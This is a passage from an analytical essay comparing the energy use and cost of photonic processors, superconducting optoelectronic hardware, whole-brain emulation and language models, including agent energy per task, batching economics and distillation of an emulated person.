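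Two photonic processors described in academic papers from April 2026 differ greatly in efficiency. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) presents a complete rack-mounted system with nine inputs and three outputs. *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS* (Zhou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip with 256 × 256 multiplying units that receives both inputs and weights as light. The table compares them with Nvidia's H200, using Meyer and colleagues' figures for the H200. Each multiplication and each addition counts as one operation.

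| Processor | Matrix | Precision | Trillion operations per second | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE, 2025 | 64 × 64 | Binary inputs | Not comparable | 2.4, or 4.2 without the laser |
| Lightmatter, 2025 | Four of 128 × 128 | 16-bit, shared scale factors | 65.5 | 0.82 |
| Meyer and colleagues, 2026 | 9 × 3 | About 11% error after averaging | 0.05 | 0.022 (projected power) |
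| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | 256 × 256 | 6-bit | 1,000 to 6,000 | 330 |
| Nvidia H200 | Electronic | 8-bit | 3,958, if it can skip zeros | 5.7 |

The complete photonic systems in the table use more energy per operation than the H200. Meyer and colleagues attribute most of their system's energy use to converters and amplifiers. Dividing the system's total power by its conversion rate gives about 210 picojoules per conversion, and the same calculation gives about 155 for Lightmatter's processor. At 155 picojoules, even a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix would need 31 femtojoules per multiplication instead of 2. Some of the Lightmatter processor's power also goes to stabilising its photonic parts, whose number grows with the area of the matrix, so a larger matrix wouldn't reduce the stabilising energy per multiplication.

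Zhou and colleagues' result is by far the most promising, and they have used the system to run a language model with half a billion weights. But 330 trillion operations per joule is only 6 femtojoules per multiplication, which leaves little energy for fetching data. If the chip read 6-bit numbers from the cache that *STEP* assumes and used each number 256 times, the reading alone would take about 150 femtojoules per multiplication. Efficiency figures for other processors also depend on which components are counted. Foradori and colleagues cite 160 trillion operations per joule for a processor called Taichi, counting only the chip, compared with 2.4 trillion for the packaged PACE, including its laser.

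Most photonic matrices are still small. The 16 × 16 core in *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) runs a small transformer by splitting its matrices into 16 × 16 blocks and adding the partial results. A 10,000 × 10,000 matrix would take 390,625 blocks. Each block does 256 multiplications for 32 conversions, so splitting a large matrix loses most of the reduction in conversions per multiplication that its size would allow.

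Companies have nevertheless begun to sell or announce optical systems for language models. Lumai, which grew out of research at Oxford, sends light through open space instead of along a flat chip. GoPhotonics' *Lumai Unveils World's First Optical Computing System for Real-Time, Billion-Parameter LLM Inference* reports that Lumai's hybrid server runs Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Electronics360's *Optical computing system runs billion-parameter LLMs in real time* (2026) repeats the company's figure of up to 90% less energy, but gives no measurement showing how much of the server that figure covers. In November 2026, Q.ANT showed a photonic processor sharing a language model with an AMD GPU. Peddie (2026) reports in *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light* that commercial systems should follow in the second half of 2027.

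### The advantage expected for large models

In *Optical Transformers*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023) give the best-known estimate of how much energy large optical processors could save. They ran samples of a transformer's multiplications on an optical setup, measured the errors and simulated whole models with those errors. The simulated models predicted text nearly as well as digital ones. They estimated that optical hardware would use over 100 times less energy than Nvidia's A100 on a model with about 500 billion weights, and over 8,000 times less on one with 4 quadrillion.

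The estimate requires a machine that loads a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix of weights once, then reuses it indefinitely, multiplying it by a vector every tenth of a nanosecond. The machine has to be this fast because holding each weight takes 5.6 microwatts. When each weight is used 10 billion times a second, holding it adds only 0.56 femtojoules to each multiplication. Anderson and colleagues think existing components are efficient enough, but nobody has built a system that is large, fast and efficient at once.

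McMahon, one of Anderson's co-authors, expects that with present electronics, optics will show no advantage in throughput or energy until matrices exceed about 10,000 × 10,000. Digital chips are also improving, by about tenfold every seven years according to Anderson and colleagues. The A100 GPU in their comparison uses 300 femtojoules per multiplication. If its successor used 10 femtojoules, as they imagine, the hundredfold advantage of optics would shrink to about threefold.

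### Five thousand useful multiplications in a hundred million

A language model suits this hardware well because, unlike a brain, it has dense matrices and weights that stay fixed during use and can be shared across many users and tokens.

Most of an optical chip would be wasted on a circuit as sparsely connected as the cortex. The 77,169 neurons under a square millimetre of cortex could form about 6 billion connections with one another, but only 300 million, or 5%, exist. If an optical chip held the connections among 10,000 of these neurons in a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix, 95 million of its 100 million devices would hold a zero. If the neurons each fire once a second, about 10 of them fire in any given millisecond, and each reaches about 500 of the others. One pass of light would therefore carry out 5,000 synaptic events, and the chip would have to read 10,000 detectors to get the results. It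 would need two conversions for each useful operation, whereas a dense matrix of the same size would do 5,000 multiplications per conversion.

Connections between distant parts of the brain are far sparser than local ones, so most blocks of a whole-brain matrix would be almost empty. An event-driven digital chip skips the zeros in such a matrix.

Holding the weights also uses a lot of energy per spike when spikes are rare. At Anderson and colleagues' 5.6 microwatts per weight, a synapse that receives one spike a second would use 5.6 microjoules between spikes, over a hundred times what the best FPGA system uses for a whole synaptic event. For 170 trillion synapses, the total is about 950 megawatts, or $92,000 of electricity per person-hour. If the hardware also included devices for the zero weights, the total would be 20 times higher at the cortical circuit's connection density. Phase-change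 weights would need no power to hold.

Learning adds another difficulty. Meyer and colleagues' array takes 62 milliseconds to rewrite all its weights, mostly because of the control electronics. In that time it could have processed 62 million input vectors. This delay hardly matters for a trained network, but in an emulation that learns, synapses change all the time. The machine would have to compute the new values elsewhere and send them in.

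Zhou and colleagues stream the weights in as light, so the hardware doesn't have to hold them, but it again has to fetch them from memory. A person's brain supplies only one vector of spikes at a time, so the hardware would use each weight only once per fetch.

### Seventeen thousand square metres

McMahon puts the density of photonic circuits at up to a million components per square centimetre, or 100 square micrometres each. With one component per synapse, a human brain would need

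*170 trillion × 100 square micrometres = 17,000 square metres*

That is well over two football pitches of chip. Published processors are much less dense, as the table shows.

| Device | Area each, in square micrometres | Area for 170 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| McMahon's upper density for photonic chips | 100 | 17,000 square metres |
| Multiplying unit, Zhou and colleagues | Up to 6,400 | 1.1 square kilometres |
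| One weight in Lightmatter's core, with its share of the circuits | 21,300 | 3.6 square kilometres |
| IBM's electronic phase-change memory cell | 9 | 1,600 square metres |

Zhou and colleagues' units don't store a weight, so they couldn't serve as synapses. Ordinary on-chip memory is more compact than anything in the table. At the density of current chips, the 5 × 10^15 transistors needed to store the brain's synaptic strengths would fit on about 50 square metres.

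Area matters because an operator pays for it. To match the engineer's $200 an hour at life speed, a machine that lasts five years can cost at most $8.8 million. Spread over 17,000 square metres, that is about $515 per square metre, or $36 for each standard 300-millimetre wafer, before subtracting the cost of electricity.

The layout might allow the machine to run at roughly 1,000 times life speed, because light would take about a microsecond to cross a square of 17,000 square metres, whereas an axon's fastest signals take more than a millisecond to cross a brain. At that speed, the wafer budget would rise to $36,000, and holding the weights would cost $92 per person-hour, or $1,800 if the zeros had devices too. As with the BrainScaleS wafers, though, the operator would need clients for 1,000 hours of one engineer's thought every hour.

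Optical hardware might also use all three dimensions. According to McMahon, visible light can resolve about 10^15 separate spots in a cube 5 centimetres on a side, six times the number of synapses in a brain. Light passing through such a block leaves little heat behind, unlike current in a stack of electronic chips. But to work as a synapse, each spot would have to hold a value, change it and receive signals from the right neurons.

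### Light between the chips

Levy and Calvert estimate that the cortex spends 35 times as much energy on communication as on computation, and light is well suited to communication. McMahon reports that an electrical signal at 10 gigahertz fades about 10,000 times faster over a given distance than an optical one. Beams of light can also cross without mixing, and one beam can reach thousands of detectors, while a digital output usually drives fewer than ten inputs directly.

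Converting a bit to light takes a fixed amount of energy, so light saves energy only over longer distances. A commercial transceiver that carries 400 gigabits a second on about 10 watts uses 25 picojoules per bit. At Cannell's 100 femtojoules per millimetre for a chip wire, light would save energy only if a bit travelled more than 25 centimetres. Converters built into the chip package could shorten that distance if they used less energy.

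Data centres already use optical links, some of them directly between electronic chips, as McMahon notes. Google has mirror-based optical switches with 136 ports each, while a chip-based prototype from PsiQuantum has eight (Downing, 2026, *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*). Mirrors take milliseconds to turn, which is too slow to route individual spikes. But the brain's long-distance wiring hardly changes from day to day, so an emulation could leave most routes in place.

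Lightmatter now concentrates on connecting chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that Lightmatter's Passage interconnect, an early product, carries 114 terabits a second. About 48 such devices could carry a brain's spikes in real time, which takes 5,400 terabits a second if each synapse gets a separate message. At the transceiver's 25 picojoules per bit, this traffic would use 136 kilowatts, or $13 of electricity an hour.

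The energy for communication is therefore affordable, and saving it would barely lower the cost of the emulation on rented GPUs, where networking came to about 3% of the rent. Faster links would help more by shortening the wait at each time step, so the same chips could supply more person-hours. Much of that wait would remain, because signals travel at similar speeds in fibre and in wires, and the chips still have to process each message. Better links also wouldn't reduce the number of chips needed to store the synapses, unless they gave processors access to cheaper memory elsewhere.

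### Single photons as spikes

*Superconducting optoelectronic circuits for neuromorphic computing* (Shainline, Buckley and colleagues, 2016), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes proposed hardware in which light carries signals between artificial neurons, much as axons do in the brain. Each neuron fires by flashing a tiny light-emitting diode (LED). Waveguides carry the photons to other neurons, where superconducting nanowires detect them one at a time. A superconductor carries current without resistance, and a single photon can disturb it enough to produce an electrical pulse. The circuits work only at about 4 kelvin, or −269 °C.

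This design avoids most of the problems of optical matrix multiplication. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so no converter has to measure its brightness. Each neuron has its own waveguides, so missing connections use no devices. Josephson junctions, superconducting switches that work at the same low temperature, perform the nonlinear step. In *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025), Shainline, Bryce Primavera and Jeff Chiles argue that communication between processors limits digital AI hardware, and that light can remove this limit.

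Even with cooling, a synaptic event could use less energy than one in the brain. A near-infrared photon carries about 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. If the LED turns 1% of its energy into photons and a tenth of them reach a detector, delivering one photon takes 0.16 femtojoules. Moving that heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature takes at least 74 times as much energy under the laws of thermodynamics, and a real refrigerator might take 500 times as much. The total would be about 80 femtojoules per synaptic event, compared with the brain's 118, and 170 trillion events a second would need 14 watts.

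That figure covers only the light, not the superconducting circuits, the electronics that drive the LEDs or the heat that leaks in from outside, which the refrigerator has to remove even when no neuron fires. But even if the LEDs were 10,000 times less efficient, the light would need about 140 kilowatts, or $13 of electricity an hour, far less than the $790 for the best FPGA system.

Size is likely to be a bigger problem than energy. Waveguides and superconducting loops are much larger than transistors, and Shainline and colleagues rely on stacking several layers of photonics to fit enough connections. If each synapse took 100 square micrometres and engineers could stack ten layers of them, a human brain would cover 1,700 square metres, or about 24,000 wafers, all of which would have to stay at 4 kelvin. To match the engineer's $200 an hour at life speed, the chips, refrigerator and electricity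 together could cost no more than $365 per wafer.

The NIST group has built many of the parts. *Relating Superconducting Optoelectronic Networks to Classical Neurodynamics* (2024) cites the group's publications on silicon LEDs joined to single-photon detectors, a layered grid of waveguides for routing signals, and programmable synapses that detect single photons and store their own strength, as an emulation would need. In the 2025 roadmap, the group reports circuits that weight incoming signals, add them up and apply a nonlinear response, as synapses and dendrites (a neuron's input branches) do. These circuits perform the functions of parts of a neuron, but an emulation needs 86 billion complete neurons that exchange light. *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons I* (2018) presents the technology as a complement to established neural hardware, not a replacement.

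## Language models: the competing way to answer a query

A language model can answer the structural engineer's client without copying any part of a brain. It predicts text one token at a time using fixed weights, none of which represents a particular neuron or memory. Sandberg expected AI designed from scratch to think more efficiently than a brain does, and language models are the first such AI to do much of the work that clients pay engineers for.

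### Joules per word

Olin-Ammentorp compares brains and language models by the energy they use per word. People converse at a median rate of about 200 words a minute, so for a 20-watt brain

*20 joules per second × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word*

A speaker uses 12 joules per word at 100 words a minute and 4 joules at 300. Olin-Ammentorp compares this with public benchmarks of 12 language models on Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips, counting two tokens as one word. The models used clearly less energy per word than the speakers.

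The comparison counts the energy used by the speaker's whole brain, including the parts that handle vision and balance. Olin-Ammentorp defends this on the grounds that nobody can switch those parts off in order to talk. A more serious problem, which Olin-Ammentorp also raises, is that thought may not need language. An engineer who considers a beam for ten minutes and then gives a 20-word verdict has used 600 joules per word. Many language models also write thousands of tokens of reasoning that the client never reads.

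The benchmarks also measure chips that are kept busy. A blog post from March 2026, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, assumes that commercial services run at half their capacity to absorb peaks in demand. It estimates that an AI worker producing 100 tokens a second draws about 650 watts, including cooling, which is 13 joules per word, twice the speaker's figure. The post's inputs are rough, but its estimate shows that the machine's advantage is small enough to disappear when chips are underused.

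### From a chat reply to an agent's working day

Energy use varies far more per answer than per word. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft Research paper in the journal *Joule*, gives a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query for a large, well-run service. A reasoning reply about 15 times longer uses about 13 times as much energy, or 3.91 watt-hours, according to a summary of the paper in Global Footprint Network's *QUESTION re energy consumption of AI for report* (2026).

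Agents, which plan a task, run programs, read the results and try again, use much more energy. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with the coding agent Claude Code. Each of his 1,138 prompts set off about 12 calls to the model and used an estimated 150 watt-hours (range 60 to 290). The table shows how long a 20-watt brain could run on these amounts of energy, and what the electricity would cost at the American industrial rate.

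| Request | Energy | Time for a 20-watt brain | Electricity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chat query | 0.31 Wh | 56 seconds | 0.003 cents |
| Long reasoning reply | 3.91 Wh | 12 minutes | 0.04 cents |
| One of Hausfather's agent prompts | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.4 cents |
| His average day of agent use | 3,000 Wh | 6 days | 29 cents |

The long reasoning reply uses slightly more energy than the engineer's brain does in ten minutes. Reasoning uses more energy mainly because it generates more tokens. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured models on Blackwell chips with and without extended thinking, and found that thinking added 21% to 75% more tokens while the energy per token changed by less than 1%. The increase in energy can be much larger. In a test reported by Fortune (2025), a slimmed-down version of DeepSeek R1 used 50 watt-hours on a set of prompts without reasoning and 7,626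 watt-hours with it.

Most of an agent's energy goes into reading. At every step, the model rereads everything the agent has done so far, so about 96% of Hausfather's 3.2 billion tokens were repeated context. The operator saves the results of earlier processing, so a repeated token takes less energy than a new one. Hausfather assumes it takes a tenth as much, in line with its price. About 0.4% of the tokens were output. Dividing all the energy by that output gives nearly 100 joules per word, 16 times the speaker's figure.

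A professional writer also uses more than 6 joules per word. Someone who spends four hours on a 2,000-word memo uses 144 joules of brain energy per word. Comparing whole tasks avoids this problem, and *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) suggests energy per successful task as a better measure for agents than energy per token. The review also describes the energy use of agents as largely unexplored, so Hausfather's estimate for one heavy user may be far from typical.

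The price of an agent's answer is much higher than the cost of its electricity. Willison (2026) reports an estimate by Simon Couch, another heavy user of Claude Code, that a day's use equals 4,400 typical queries and costs $15 to $20 at the developer's list prices. At 0.3 watt-hours per query, the electricity costs about 13 cents, less than 1% of the price. If Hausfather's prompts cost as much per watt-hour as Couch's, each one costs about $2, compared with $33 for ten minutes of the engineer's time.

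### One copy of the weights for many users

Language models owe much of their efficiency to batching, which means answering many requests at once from one loaded copy of the weights. To produce a token, a chip has to bring nearly all the model's weights from memory to its arithmetic circuits. If 50 users are waiting for their next token, the chip can fetch each weight once and use it 50 times. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy as

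*Energy per token ≈ (m × b + k) ÷ b = m + k ÷ b*

Here b is the number of simultaneous requests, k is the energy needed to fetch the weights once, and m is the energy each request adds.

A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights fills 70 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Reading the weights takes the chip about 21 milliseconds and, at 700 watts, about 15 joules, so k is 15. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.2 joules if the chip runs at half its peak speed, so m is 0.2.

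| Simultaneous requests | Energy per token | Energy per word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2 joules | 30 joules |
| 6 | 2.7 joules | 5.4 joules |
| 60 | 0.45 joules | 0.9 joules |

With one user, this model uses five times as much energy per word as the human speaker. It uses less than the speaker only when it serves at least six users at once. The brain uses 6 joules per word while serving one user, and it doesn't have to wait for other queries to fill a batch.

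Larger batches make each user wait longer for the next token, and they need more memory, because the chip has to hold every user's context. In a model of this size, each token of context takes very roughly 160 kilobytes, so the 10 gigabytes left on the chip can hold about 60 conversations of a thousand tokens each. That isn't enough for even one 68,000-token prompt, which *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) gives as the median length for agents. Operators therefore spread large models over many chips, but long contexts still reduce the number of users each chip can serve. The *Joule* paper gives this as one reason reasoning and agent queries use so much energy.

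*Where Does the Energy Go?* measured both effects. Raising the load from 1 to 16 requests a second made the system 3.2 times as efficient. An agent working alone, one step after another, used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server, partly because the chips sat idle while the agent's programs ran.

### Why copies of a person share less

Batching works because a language model's weights don't change while it answers. Information about a client's building goes into the model's context, which is separate from the weights, so the same weights can serve another client at the same time. The engineer's brain learns by changing its synapses, so copies that read different drawings end up with different synapses.

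Freezing the copies' long-term learning would let them share some of their data. Nobody seems to have estimated how much, but the size of a synapse's record allows a rough inference. A frozen synapse takes about 10 bytes in the emulation on rented GPUs. Suppose 6 of them store the address and strength, which are the same in every copy, and 4 store the short-term state, which depends on the copy's recent spikes. The memory requirement then has the same form as Olin-Ammentorp's formula:

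*Bytes per synapse for each copy = 4 + (6 ÷ number of copies)*

A single copy of a digital person needs 10 bytes per synapse, and with ten copies, each needs 4.6 bytes. With a million copies, each still needs 4 bytes, so it takes 8,500 H100s instead of the 21,000 needed for a single copy. The price of a person-hour at life speed falls from $42,500 to $17,000, a saving of 60%. Serving 60 users instead of one cuts the language model's energy per token by 97%, because the users can share almost everything in it.

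An operator could also drop the synapses' short-term changes, which would leave each copy with little data of its own apart from its neurons' voltages. But each copy would still have to update its own neurons, which takes 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This would require about 2,200 H100s using 16-bit numbers, so a person-hour would cost at least $4,500 however many copies shared the synapses. Simpler neurons would lower this minimum, but might not reproduce everything the detailed ones were meant to.

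Copies that keep learning might still share one stored set of the original synapses if each copy stored only its changes. If ten minutes' work altered 1% of the synapses, the changes would take up about 20 terabytes at 12 bytes per altered synapse, enough to fill the memory of 250 H100s. But under common learning rules, nearly every spike adjusts a synapse slightly. If neurons fired once a second, most synapses would change within seconds, and each copy would soon need a complete set of its own. The operator could ignore the smallest changes, but nobody knows how many can be discarded without erasing a memory.

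### Has AI caught up with humans in energy per query?

When asked about AI's electricity use in February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that humans take energy to train too. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that it takes "20 years of life, and all of the food you eat during that time". Altman also counted the evolution of the 100 billion people who had ever lived as part of that training. He thought the fair comparison was between the energy a human and a trained AI model use to answer a question, and that by this measure AI had probably caught up with humans in energy efficiency.

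For short questions, the figures support him. The median query uses as much energy as a brain does in 56 seconds, or a whole body, at about 100 watts, in 11 seconds. Few people could read a question and write a useful reply in that time. For agents, the result depends on the task. One of Hausfather's prompts uses as much energy as a brain does in 7.5 hours or a body in 1.5 hours, so the agent has to replace more than that much human work to use less energy than a person.

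Altman's comparison leaves out training on both sides, and including it would favor the AI. Raising a person for twenty years at 100 watts takes about 17,500 kilowatt-hours. Spread over a career of 80,000 working hours, that adds 36 watt-hours to a ten-minute answer, eleven times what the brain uses during those ten minutes. According to Ostrovsky, a frontier model's final training run takes about 10^26 operations, which is roughly 50 million kilowatt-hours if H100s run at 40% of their peak speed. That equals nearly 3,000 upbringings, and AI companies use many times more computing on experiments than on final runs. But a popular model serves so many people that a free chatbot's reply takes about 0.6 watt-hours, even including its share of development.

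AI compares less well with humans on the energy used for learning than on the energy used for answering. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that 25 years of human life take about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards. People also keep learning with little extra energy, while a model usually needs another round of training to change its weights. Including the energy used by evolution doesn't help Altman's case much, because language models learned from text that those 100 billion people and their descendants wrote, so that energy belongs on both sides of the comparison.

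A harder objection is that the human would use most of the energy even without the client's question. Ten minutes of thought about it adds about 0.17 watt-hours to what the brain uses at rest, roughly half of what the median chat query uses. If the client asks a chatbot instead, the engineer still uses almost as much energy, and total energy use goes up.

The same issue affects comparisons of carbon emissions. Melbourne Business School's *AI agents are scaling fast and so is their energy footprint* cites a 2024 study in which AI emitted up to 1,500 times less carbon per page than a human writer. A ratio that large probably requires counting a share of the emissions from heating, travel and the rest of the writer's life, most of which continue whether or not the page gets written. Counting all of them makes sense only when considering how many people there should be, which someone choosing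 between an engineer and a chatbot is rarely doing.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to a digital person. An emulation's chips use energy only because someone wants it to think, so the full amount counts, as it does for a language model. All of an emulation's copies could also share one upbringing, which would spread its energy use over all their answers. But if an emulation drew 8 megawatts, as the best digital hardware measured on the cortical benchmark implies, ten minutes of its thought would take about 1.4 million watt-hours, as much as 9,000 of Hausfather's prompts.

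### A ceiling on the price of generic work

Clients who only want a correct answer won't pay more for an emulated engineer's answer than for an equally good one from a language model. If the language model's price is less than the emulation costs to run, nobody will make the copies that Hanson describes.

The LessWrong essay compares the price of a 2,000-word memo from a language model with the price of one from an emulation. The language model would use about 3,000 tokens, which cost 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million. The emulation would need several hours at $40,000 each, so the essay estimates that it would cost about a million times as much. If the memo takes four hours of work, the emulation costs $160,000 at human speed or $32,000 at five times human speed, which is between 400,000 and 5 million times the price of the tokens. The human engineer, at $800, costs about ten thousand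 times as much as the tokens.

This understates the model's cost, because a few cents pay only for writing the memo down. An agent would also have to read the drawings, run the calculations and correct its mistakes. If that took ten prompts at $2 each, the memo would cost $20, and the emulation would cost 1,600 to 8,000 times as much.

Reliability matters as well. An agent that fails half the time needs more attempts, and someone has to check each one:

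*Cost per finished task = (price of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ share of attempts that succeed*

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents finished an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Suppose an agent attempts a three-hour engineering task for $20, and checking the result takes $50 of an engineer's time (15 minutes). At a 46% success rate, each finished task costs an average of $152, including the failed attempts. An emulation that needed no checking could charge up to that much for the same task, or about $51 an hour. At March's success rate, seven months earlier, it could have charged twice as much, about $101 an hour.

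The ceiling also depends on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of the time on complex code for running models. With the same prices, a 25% success rate puts the ceiling at $93 an hour and a 79% rate puts it at $30. All these figures are far below the $8,000 to $40,000 that an hour of emulation costs. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. For tasks that agents can't do at all, they set no ceiling.

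OpenAI's spending shows that employers will nevertheless pay a great deal for machine thought. Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the top of the range at $23,000. Emberson describes the growth in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices. The same $2,400 would pay for 12 hours of the engineer's time or 4 to 18 minutes of an emulation's.

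Even a firm that can use thousands of dollars' worth of machine work a day would have to give up a lot of AI to run one emulated researcher. By the throughput figures in *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, eight chips can keep about 15 AI workers writing at 100 tokens a second, so the 20,000 GPUs used by one emulation could run about 37,500. At frontier prices, each of these workers costs roughly $4 to $9 for an hour of continuous output. The firm would choose the emulated researcher only if one copy, thinking at one to five times human speed, contributed more than all 37,500 AI workers combined.

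### Training a smaller network to imitate the person

An emulation might become competitive if it could be made to run like a language model. Distillation might achieve this by training a smaller network, the student, to reproduce the emulation's outputs. The student's weights would be fixed after training, so one loaded copy could serve many clients. Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain's performance suggests that a smaller computation could work, though it doesn't show that training could find it.

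The cost of this would depend on what the student learns from. If it can learn from the activity inside the emulation, each second of brain time supplies about 86 billion spikes. The builders might replace one brain region at a time with a small network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. According to the LessWrong essay, this could be fast and fairly cheap if the brain divides cleanly into such regions.

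A student trained only on behaviour has much less to learn from. Olin-Ammentorp cites research estimating that humans produce around 10 bits a second in speech and many other tasks. An hour of behaviour therefore contains about 4.5 kilobytes of information and costs the operator up to $40,000. Collecting one gigabyte would take about 25 years of the emulation's experience and cost $1.8 billion to $8.9 billion.

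A student that started as an ordinary language model would need much less, because it would already know English and engineering. A thousand hours of conversation, or about 12 million words at speaking speed, might teach it a good deal about one engineer's opinions. Recording the living engineer for that long would cost $200,000, compared with $8 million or more for the emulation, so copying the engineer's behaviour is a poor reason on its own to build the emulation. But the emulation would also let users put the same question to the same mental state many times, or ask about situations the engineer never met, which could matter if the engineer had died.

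The LessWrong essay offers a guess that a student model could learn to reproduce a person's next few seconds of response at a reasonable cost. It expresses much less confidence that a student could learn how someone's beliefs and memories develop over months or years. Teaching that might require running the emulation through those months, perhaps many times with different experiences. The essay also points out that generating this training data would put a person through years of life, which raises moral questions that recording an engineer at work does not.

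Distillation also loses some of the emulation's value. The student would match the engineer's answers on questions like those in its training data, but it would not contain the machinery that produced those answers. On an unusual question, it might give a plausible but made-up reply, as a model trained on someone's diary would. The builders could check its answers against the emulation's for as long as they could afford to keep the emulation running. To make the student as cheap as ordinary AI, they would also have to leave out human habits of thought that slow it down, and a client who only wants engineering would then have no reason to choose it over ordinary AI.

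### When only one person will do

Some clients want a particular person's judgement, and an ordinary language model isn't a full substitute for it. The owner of an unusual building may want to ask its late designer why a column stands where it does. A company might want its founder's view of a merger, or a family might want a grandparent's advice. Whoever owns that person's emulation would face little of the competition in Hanson's model.

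Buyers might pay a lot for a digital person. An executive who earns $20 million for 2,500 hours of work a year costs $8,000 an hour, which is the bottom of the LessWrong essay's range. If that executive's decisions are worth the salary, a faithful copy might be worth its rent. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* predicts that once AI can do all information work, people will value work for being "done by a human", much as they still pay for hand-finished mechanical watches.

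But it's unclear whether buyers who value human work would accept an emulation as human. The blog post gives the example of a psychotherapist, who is valuable because another consciousness is present, and some patients would doubt that a program is conscious. Legal requirements might be harder to meet. A client who needs a licensed engineer to sign a drawing needs someone who can be sued or lose a licence, and a legislature would have to decide whether an emulation qualifies.

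Cheaper sources can also answer many questions about a particular person. The designer's drawings, letters and calculations may explain why the column is there, and a language model can search them in minutes. If the records don't contain the answer, the designer may have forgotten it too. While the designer is alive, the client can pay them $200 an hour to answer. The emulation is most useful when the designer has died, the records don't contain the answer, and the memory survived in a brain that someone preserved and scanned well enough to recover it.

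Those cases also tend to produce few questions. If a $4 billion scan served 10,000 questions about one architect's buildings, it would add $400,000 to the cost of each question. Someone famous enough to attract far more clients would probably have left a large written record, and those clients could instead query a language model trained on it.
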